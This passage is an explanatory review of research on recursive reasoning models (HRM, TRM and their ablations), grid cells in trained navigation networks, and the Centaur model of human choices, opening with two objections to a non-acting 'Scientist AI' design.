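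A second objection is that an accurate predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carry out each answer. The safety of the design would then depend on who controls access to it. Even if nobody did this, its answers could change the world, because people act on predictions. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure.

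One objection to a Scientist AI is that a system that doesn't act may learn less. An ideal reasoner would lose nothing by letting others run the tests, provided they were informative, because it would consider every explanation and update all of them correctly. The watchers in the study by Samiei and colleagues fell short of this ideal, as did the networks that learned from recorded Atari play. A real Scientist AI would be a neural network that approximates the ideal, so it could keep errors that nobody happens to test. Having it recommend experiments should help expose these errors, but people would have to run the experiments, which would be slower than letting an agent do it.

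## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its ablations

Like Nested Learning, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) borrows the idea that the brain works at several speeds, but in HRM's case other researchers tested the parts one by one. Sapient Intelligence, a research lab in Singapore, released HRM in June 2025. The model solves grid puzzles and has only 27 million weights.

### A slow planner and a fast worker

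Language models get around the transformer's fixed number of layers by writing out intermediate steps. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted a network to do these extra steps internally, as they thought the brain does. They took three ideas from neuroscience. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas. Brain rhythms, such as theta and gamma waves, run at different speeds. Feedback connections let the brain refine its initial representations.

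HRM has two modules, each a small transformer with its own weights and its own state. The designers intended the slow module for planning and the fast one for detailed work. If x is the puzzle, z_L the fast state and z_H the slow state, one pass works like this:

1. The fast module updates its state twice: z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x).
2. The slow module updates its state once: z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L).
3. The network repeats both steps, then reads its answer from z_H.

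An outer loop runs up to 16 of these passes, each starting from the previous pass's final states. During training, the system compares its answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the weights. A small learned component decides when to stop. With four layers in each module, six updates in a pass and 16 passes, a puzzle can go through 384 layers.

The two speeds are supposed to stop the network from settling too early. Suppose the fast state moves halfway towards a target at each step. If the target is 8, the state goes from 0 to 4, 6 and 7, and the steps soon become too small to matter. If the slow module then moves the target to 16, the next step grows to 4.5.

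Wang, Li and colleagues also backpropagated the error through only the last update of each module, partly because the brain is unlikely to keep a full record of its past states to learn from.

They then compared the trained network with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent directions a group of units varies in:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation in direction i. Four equal amounts give a ratio of 4, while amounts of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. After training on Sudoku, the slow module scored 90 and the fast one 30, or about 3 to 1, compared with about 2.25 to 1 in the mouse cortex. Both modules scored about 41 before training, so the difference was learned. Wang, Li and colleagues stressed that this evidence is only correlational, and added in a footnote that the modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms. The similarity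 to the cortex also doesn't predict which puzzles the network will solve.

### Where the ARC-AGI score came from

An ARC-AGI task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, and the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 2025.

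HRM solved about 41% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, compared with 21% for a transformer of the same size. But by the designers' description, HRM had both a hierarchy and an adaptive outer loop that the transformer lacked, so the comparison couldn't show which one helped.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, separated them. The foundation first ran HRM on tasks that are not available online, where it scored 32%, nine points lower than on the public tasks. That drop is larger than usual, but a model that had overfitted the public tasks might have scored 10% or less, so HRM's ability was real. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

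ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of equal size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. Without any extra tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. With only one pass, the two models scored the same. HRM also did more computation, which may explain some of the remaining gap. The hierarchy therefore contributed little to the score.

The outer loop contributed far more. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the one-pass score. Most of the benefit came from refining answers during training. Even when ARC Prize allowed only one pass at test time, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass. Training the network to improve unfinished answers seems to have improved its first answer too.

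ARC Prize also tested how much HRM had learned about puzzles in general. The original training set contained the examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, plus 560 other tasks. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the evaluation tasks' examples, the model still scored 31%, about 10 points less than with the full set. Most of its performance therefore came from fitting the particular tasks in the test.

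This is because HRM never receives the examples together with the new grid, as a person or a language model does. During training, each example is a separate item, and the network learns an identifying vector for every rotated or recoloured version of each task. At test time it gets the new grid and the vector. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted 448.7 million numbers in the table of vectors, against 27.3 million in the network. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that a trained copy of HRM's best-known successor depended on having the correct identifier.

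HRM's training data never included the answers to the test grids, so its result wasn't cheating. But HRM can't attempt a task, including a hidden one, until it has trained on that task's examples. It learns each puzzle by changing its weights, which is far from the human ability to look at two or three examples of something unfamiliar and respond.

### Dropping the biological argument

Other groups confirmed that HRM did not need its hierarchy. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and doubled the layers in the fast one. This version did about as well on Sudoku and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also questioned the claim that HRM learns in a more brain-like way. Diffusion models, which generate images, avoid sending errors back through time in much the same way, and HRM still passes errors from layer to layer,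 which is hard to reconcile with biology.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested whether the two modules do the jobs they were designed for. The developing solution was mainly in the slow state on Sudoku, but on mazes it was mainly in the fast state until the final readout. From the fifth pass on, swapping in the fast state from a different maze spoiled 43–56% of valid paths, while swapping the slow state did little until the end. The labels "planner" and "worker" therefore don't describe a stable division of labour.

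The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) kept HRM's loops but dropped its biological rationale. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objected that the HRM paper relied on biological arguments and had no ablation table, so readers couldn't tell which parts helped. In her simpler interpretation, the slow state is the current answer and the fast state is scratch work for improving it. One small two-layer network can update both, because the presence or absence of the puzzle in its input indicates which state to update.

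She tested this on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles with 1,000 for training and about 423,000 for testing. HRM solved 55.0% of the test puzzles and TRM 87.4%, with about a fifth of the weights. Changing one part of TRM at a time gave these results:

| Version of TRM | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Full model: one network, two states | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
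| Seven states | 77.6% |
| Attention between the cells, as in HRM | 74.7% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| HRM's short learning path | 56.5% |

HRM lost the most accuracy from its short learning path, a feature its designers had defended as biologically plausible. Letting the error travel back through a full cycle of seven updates raised accuracy by 31 points. Some of TRM's lead over HRM came from a change specific to Sudoku, replacing attention with a simpler way of mixing information between cells. That version solved no mazes. With attention, TRM beat HRM by 85.3% to 74.5% on mazes, 44.6% to 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% to 5.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

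Separate networks were therefore unnecessary on Sudoku, though they may not always hurt. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate modules with the same total number of weights. The shared version did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while the separate version did slightly better on Sudoku.

TRM dropped the brain analogy but kept the two states, updating its answer once for every six updates of its scratch work. With a single state, it scored 15.5 points lower. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributed the drop to the single state having to hold both the answer and the reasoning.

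### One state at many speeds

In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026), Glass, Zhang and Swoboda argued instead that the slow state acts as regularisation, a term for anything in a network's design or training that discourages it from memorising its examples. The answer can reach the output only through this state, which changes slowly, so the network can't easily learn a shortcut from each training puzzle to its solution.

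If so, a single state should work as long as part of it changes slowly. Their model has one state s of 512 numbers for each cell, and updates it with a running average:

s ← (1 − a) · s + a · (the network's latest output)

Each of the 512 numbers has its own fixed rate a, from 1 down to 1/49. If a number is 0 and the network's output is 1, the fastest rate moves it straight to 1, a rate of 1/7 moves it to 0.14, and the slowest moves it to 0.02. At the slowest rate, half of the old value remains after 34 updates. The model's answer is read only from the slower half of the numbers. The team also varied the rates at random during training, which made little difference to the final score.

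| Version | Training puzzles solved | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 99.3% | 55.0% |
| Averaging at a single speed | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| Many speeds, answer read from the whole state | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| Many speeds, answer read from the slower half | 95.6% | 91.2% |

Without averaging, the network solved nearly every training puzzle but only about half of the new ones, which is consistent with memorising. Averaging made it slightly worse on the training puzzles and far better on new ones. Most of the gain came from averaging at all, and the spread of speeds added about 9 points. These scores are means over only two training runs. Both runs of the full design clearly beat both single-speed runs, but when the model read its answer from the whole state, one of the two runs was hardly better than a single speed.

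Glass and colleagues also retrained TRM with the same data and computation. It peaked at 88.3% but fell to 77.3% by the end of training, while the new model stayed above 90%. The new model also beat TRM on a set of pencil puzzles, matched it on mazes, and scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, above TRM's published score. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 8.3%, far below the 91.25% of the winning contest entry in 2026.

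HRM's designers expected the slow part to plan, as the comparison with the cortex suggested. Its main benefit on these puzzles seems instead to be that it makes memorising harder, which matters because there are only 1,000 training puzzles. Neri and colleagues added a state of intermediate speed to HRM, TRM and a similar model and found no consistent gain, though their training budget was so small that every version solved almost nothing.

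### Beyond the training range

New Sudoku puzzles of the same kind test in-distribution generalisation. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also built an out-of-distribution test from arithmetic. The model gets a list of digits and a target result, and must fill in the missing plus, minus, times and divide signs. The target results were between 0 and 101 in training and between 102 and 201 in the harder test.

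| Model | Results up to 101 | Results from 102 to 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without a loop | 78.5% | 7.5% |
| HRM | 92.0% | 13.8% |
| TRM | 98.8% | 36.2% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | 96.3% | 71.2% |

HRM learned the task well but failed on larger numbers. The best model shares one module between the two states, limits how far the state can move at each update, and propagates the error back through an intermediate number of updates. Another setting, which propagated the error through the same number of updates but placed them differently, scored 99.6% within the training range and only 17.9% outside it. The team compared settings by their scores on the harder test, apparently with one run each, so the best model's 71.2% is probably optimistic. The comparison still shows that a training detail with no counterpart in the brain analogy can determine whether a looped network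 extrapolates.

### Language models with two speeds

The best evidence for separate modules comes from language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who include some of HRM's inventors, built a billion-weight language model on the same design. For each word, the fast module runs three times and the slow one once, and then both repeat. Training took 46 hours and cost about $1,500.

They also changed the training method. The model trained only on pairs of instructions and responses, learned only from errors in the response, and could read the whole instruction at once instead of from left to right. To separate these changes from the architecture, they trained HRM and an ordinary transformer both ways, with the same amount of computation:

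| Benchmark | Model | Standard training | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Transformer | 40.6% | 53.2% |
| | HRM | 43.7% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | Transformer | 48.4% | 75.1% |
| | HRM | 66.2% | 84.5% |

HRM scored higher every time, by 3 to 18 points, although on both benchmarks the new training raised scores more than changing the architecture did. HRM also beat a transformer that repeats a single module at one speed, scoring 82.2 to its 76.2 on a reading test that involves arithmetic.

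A version with shared weights, like TRM, was unstable at this size. But the team had cut its number of loops to keep the computation equal, because a shared module contains all the weights and so takes twice as much computation to run as either half of HRM. At 0.6 billion weights with the full number of loops, the shared version trained well and scored about the same as HRM, but used twice the computation. Separate modules may therefore save computation in language models without making them more accurate.

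*Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) reported a much bigger effect from two speeds. With about 1.2 billion weights, a network that repeated one block uniformly got stuck at a loss of about 7.6 in all five runs, while a two-speed network reached 4.18. These losses correspond to giving the correct next word a probability of about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 65. But the two-speed network also had gates that limited each update and a different learning path, so the speeds may not be the cause. Wang, Liu and colleagues' single-speed network learned without trouble, which suggests that Han's failed for some reason other than having a single speed. Under equal settings, Han's two-speed network was slightly worse than an ordinary four-layer transformer.

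The slow module does at least have a distinct role after training. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) trained an English and Danish model with the same design and 1.78 billion weights, then changed the number of updates without retraining. The original schedule, with three fast updates per cycle and two slow updates in total, scored 86.7% on school maths problems. The score fell to 81.1% with two fast updates per cycle and 84.4% with five, but to 0.5% with three slow updates and zero with one. The team points out that this shows only that one trained model had adapted to its schedule, and another model might learn to use a different number of slow updates.

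None of these language studies tested a single state averaged at many speeds, the design that replaced the two states on Sudoku. So it is still unclear whether language models benefit from two modules or only from having something that changes slowly.

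## Networks that resemble brains or predict human choices: grid cells and Centaur

HRM's resemblance to the mouse cortex was only a side result, but other researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from similarities between models and brains or human behavior. Some have argued that if a trained network develops the brain's activity patterns, its training task explains why the brain has them. Others hope that a model that predicts people's choices in many experiments will predict them in any experiment. Grid cells are the best-studied example of a brain activity pattern that networks reproduce, and a language model called Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to predict human choices.

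### Grid cells in trained networks

A place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in one or a few spots. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in modules, groups that share a spacing, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Many neuroscientists think these cells help with path integration, which means working out one's position by adding up one's movements. An animal that walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north can work out that its starting point is 5 metres away, even in the dark.

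In 2018 two groups trained networks on this task. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, gave recurrent networks the velocity of a simulated animal and trained them to navigate. Some units developed grid-like patterns, and others responded to borders or in bands, as real neurons do. The order in which the grid-like and border patterns appeared was also consistent with studies of young animals. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported hexagonal patterns in a more complex network and concluded that these emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate. Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of grid cells, called the work "very exciting", according to The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*.

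These networks resembled real grid cells less closely than they first appeared to. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) pointed out that Cueva and Wei's grids were square, and that the most grid-like units in Banino's network scored no higher than smoothed random noise. When a wall of the training arena was removed and the simulated animal walked past where it had stood, the activity of Banino's network usually froze at its boundary values, whereas real grid cells keep firing in their pattern.

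Sorscher and colleagues fixed both problems with separate changes. Preventing the units' activity from going below zero produced regular hexagonal grids, which made the network look more like the brain. They credited the better out-of-distribution generalisation to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which let the network track its position well beyond the walls.

### What 11,000 networks learned

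*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested how often path integration produces grid cells. The researchers trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated room 2.2 metres square, varying the type of network, the training algorithm, the starting weights and the form of the output. Most of the networks learned to estimate their position to within 10 cm. Fewer than 10% of these had any possible grid-like units, even though one unit above the threshold was enough for a network to count. The researchers also concentrated on settings that had produced grids in earlier papers, so the proportion among all possible networks is probably lower.

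The form of the output made most of the difference:

| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Its coordinates | No |
| The activity of place cells, each with a plain bump around one spot | No |
| The same, with a ring of inhibition around each bump | Rarely |
| One specific version of the ring, called a difference of softmaxes | Yes, at the right width |
| That version, with several bumps of different sizes per cell | No |

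The ring matters because it already contains a repeating pattern. Suppose a place cell's target activity at distance d from its preferred spot is

exp(−d²/2σ²) − ¼ · exp(−d²/8σ²)

where σ is the width of the bump. Any such shape is a mixture of waves of different lengths. In a plain bump, the longest waves are the strongest, so nothing repeats within the room. Subtracting the second, wider bump cancels the longest waves, and the strongest wave left repeats about every 6.5σ, or 78 cm if σ is 12 cm. A network that has to produce many of these shapes can build them from waves of that length, and three such waves at 60° to one another add up to a hexagonal grid.

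Schaeffer and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Grid spacing increased with the target width the researchers chose, so it can't serve as a prediction about the brain. Almost every network developed only one spacing, while animals have several. The effect was also fragile, since a target width of 12 cm worked well but 11 and 13 cm did not. Real place cells vary in size, often have several preferred spots and have no ring of inhibition. When the team built variety into the targets, the networks tracked their position just as accurately, but the grids disappeared.

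### The reply, and what both sides accept

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grids emerge robustly when their theory predicts them and not otherwise. The theory does explain why the ring and keeping activity above zero matter.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that the theory is about the networks' outputs, not path integration. They cited the other side's finding that simple networks with no information about movement can also develop grids from these targets. Their own networks developed grids only occasionally, even at settings where the theory predicts them. The other side had also released code that produced square grids from plain bumps, but these grids vanished after changes to details such as the learning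 rate, though the networks still tracked position accurately.

Both sides accept that the grids depend on the form of the output. They disagree about whether that form is a reasonable assumption about the brain, and so far the recordings support the critics. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks.

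Path integration may still be part of the explanation. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* lists several additional requirements that can produce grid-like units, such as making distances in neural activity match distances in space, but its own network tracks position without any grid cells. Removing the most grid-like units badly damaged tracking in Sorscher and colleagues' network, but *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* attributes path integration in its simulated agents to other cells.

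Because a grid cell's firing pattern repeats in two directions, the joint activity of a module of grid cells moves over a surface shaped like a doughnut. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) reports this structure in ten-day-old rat pups, before their eyes and ears open and before they explore. Unlike the networks, then, an individual rat doesn't need to practise navigating to acquire it. Evolution may still have favoured the structure because it helps with navigation, but simulations that train one network on one task don't test that directly.

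### Noise that predicts neurons

Sorscher and colleagues also fitted their network to recordings from 778 entorhinal neurons in rats, much as Brain-Score does for vision. The network predicted the neurons' activity almost as well as recordings from another rat did. So did random patterns with the same averages and correlations as the real ones, which shows that a nearly perfect score was possible without any navigation.

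Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such scores mainly reflect how varied a network's activity is. They found that networks with a higher participation ratio, the measure used on HRM, better predicted the activity of mouse neurons. Other groups later found the same relationship in monkey vision and human hearing. More varied activity gives the fitted formula more patterns to combine.

Even a perfect match would leave two gaps in the argument. Different tasks can lead to the same activity, so we can't identify the task from the activity. A single task can also have many solutions, and which one the brain uses may depend on its energy supply, its number of neurons and the accidents of evolution. Schaeffer and colleagues expect broad features to carry over more reliably than the behaviour of single cells. For example, any system that finds ripe apples in photographs needs some representation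 of round red objects, but we can infer little from that about how a particular neuron will respond.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature in July 2025 by Binz, Akata and colleagues, describes a model that matches human behaviour rather than brain activity. The team wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including slot-machine games, memory tests and choices between lotteries. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Meta's language model with 70 billion weights, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened to that person so far in the experiment. Training left the original weights fixed and adjusted only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

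The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. Centaur was compared with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
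| New story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure (three slot machines) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Scores in different rows aren't comparable because the experiments offer different numbers of options.

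The 0.44 comes from an in-distribution test, in which the team trained on nine-tenths of the people in each experiment and tested on the rest. The other three rows test out-of-distribution generalisation, though the tasks are fairly similar to those in the training data. The magic-carpet experiment has the same underlying rules as the spaceship one, and Psych-101 contains slot-machine games with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning differs most from the training data. Centaur improved on Llama there, but the team had no psychologists' model to compare it with.

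### Two rules that fit the same choices

Testing more people on familiar experiments can't replace these tests. Suppose one model of human choice always picks the lottery with the higher average payout, and another always picks the one more likely to pay out at all. Psychologists have tested people on the first two problems below, and everyone chose lottery 1.

| Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 | Higher average payout | More likely to pay |
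|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 points | 50% chance of 4 points | Lottery 1 | Lottery 1 |
| 90% chance of 5 points | 40% chance of 6 points | Lottery 1 | Lottery 1 |
| 80% chance of 4 points | 3 points for certain | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 |

Both models perfectly predict every choice on the first two problems, however many people take part. On the third problem the average payouts are 3.2 and 3, so the models disagree, and at least one must be wrong about each person. A language model with billions of weights could have learned either rule, or a mixture that nobody has thought of.

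### Removing the instructions

Centaur might have learned to predict choices without using the task at all. Its input includes all of a person's earlier choices, and people are often repetitive, so it could predict the next choice from the pattern of previous ones. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes two 2025 studies in which Centaur kept most of its accuracy with less information about the task. Xie and Zhu gave it little more than the earlier choices, and Liu and Ding removed the instructions. Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with misleading ones, such as an order always to give the same answer, and Centaur still predicted the choices people had made in the original task.

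The misleading instructions are a weaker test than they seem, because if the record shows that someone hasn't been following an instruction, a sensible observer wouldn't expect them to start. But the experiments do show that a good score doesn't prove Centaur understood the task.

Some of Binz and colleagues' own evidence is harder to explain by copying. They had Centaur play whole sessions by itself, with no human choices in the record. In a game with two slot machines, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In another test, it predicted human players in economic games with 64% accuracy, but artificial players with only 35%. People in the original study were also better at predicting human players than artificial ones.

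Oh and Gobet repeated the removals more systematically, using eight smaller models that they had fine-tuned on the same data. Their measure is

information kept = (ln k − score with parts removed) / (ln k − original score)

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. With two options and an original score of 0.44, a score of 0.48 after the removal would mean that the model kept (0.69 − 0.48)/(0.69 − 0.44), or 84% of what it had learned.

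| What the prompt contained | Information kept, average of 27 experiments |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| No details of what people saw or what their choices earned | −12% |
| Almost nothing but earlier choices | −26% |

The small effect of removing the instructions matches Liu and Ding's finding. Xie and Zhu's result held on the two of their tasks in which choices depend on earlier ones, but not on average. These models clearly used the details of the tasks. The negative numbers probably overstate how much they relied on them, because a prompt with the details blanked out is unlike anything in training and may confuse a model in other ways.

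### What limits transfer

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, and published the results in August 2026. On familiar experiments, model size made little difference. Fine-tuning improved the score of a model with 0.6 billion weights from 0.731 to 0.528 (lower is better), while a fine-tuned model 23 times as large scored only 0.019 better. With enough added weights, the smaller model matched Centaur.

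The models were then tested on 18 experiments from a newer collection, Psych-201. The eight most comparable models had scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments, but they scored between 0.788 and 1.033 on the new ones, where the largest model in each family did best. All fourteen models fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments had beaten the best ordinary language model on familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones.

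Oh and Gobet conclude that the range of experiments in the training data limits these models more than their size does. This is plausible and fits the lottery example, but they didn't test it directly, because when they cut the amount of data, they always kept some people from all 160 experiments. They also acknowledge that the training method may be partly responsible. They recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people are in a familiar experiment, which would show psychologists how much their theories still leave out.

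### A memory made of clocks

Grid cells have also inspired a proposal about generalisation. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027), a preprint from November 2026, starts from "quus", an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Quus gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. A child who has added only small numbers has no evidence against quus, yet she will say that 57 + 1 is 58, not 5.

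He and Wu's explanation is that a learner shouldn't base its decisions on anything that takes new values as a problem gets longer. Suppose a network has to repeat a string of symbols backwards. If it stores each symbol under its position and was trained on strings of up to 40, it hasn't learned what to do with position 41. It could instead move a counter up one step for each symbol it reads and down one step for each symbol it repeats. At each answer, it looks up the symbol it read when the counter last had its current value. This rule works at any length because it depends only on whether two counter values match.

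The counter consists of several rings that turn together, and He and Wu identify these rings with the modules of grid cells. A ring of 3 positions and a ring of 4 return to the same combination only after 12 steps. Rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 have 28 positions in total but can distinguish 2,310 moments. He and Wu built this memory into their system by hand and trained only the controller that moves the rings.

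They trained the system on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500, using 15 simple tasks such as reversing, copying and adding binary numbers. It solved nine, including five that neither their LSTMs nor their transformers solved, and failed on multiplication, square roots, bracketed arithmetic and three others. Of its training runs that mastered the short strings, 27 of 30 generalized to the long ones, compared with 12 of 19 for LSTMs and none of 19 for transformers.

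The theory also predicts how the system should fail. If the rings distinguish L moments and a string of random bits has n symbols, with n larger than L, the first L answers should be right and the rest should be right half the time by chance:

accuracy = (L + ½ · (n − L)) / n

With L = 60 and n = 240, this gives 62.5%. The measured accuracy for reversal was within 0.27 percentage points of the predicted curve on average. He and Wu could also replace the rings with larger ones after training. With rings of 11 to 23 positions, systems trained on at most five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without an error.

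Few brain comparisons in this field have produced a prediction this exact. But the formula follows from the arithmetic of repeating counters and would hold even if grid cells didn't exist. The benchmarks are also modest. The transformers had only five small layers, and earlier networks with a built-in stack or tape had already extrapolated on the five tasks that set the system apart. Having the right memory also didn't guarantee that the controllers learned the right rule. After training on sums of up to ten symbols, they learned something like quus, which agreed with addition on those sums but gave wrong answers on longer ones. Training on sums of up to twenty symbols almost removed the error.

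The biological claim has to be tested separately, with experiments on animals. For example, if it is correct, damage to the part of the entorhinal cortex containing the grid cells with the widest spacing between firing locations should shorten the sequences an animal can remember exactly.
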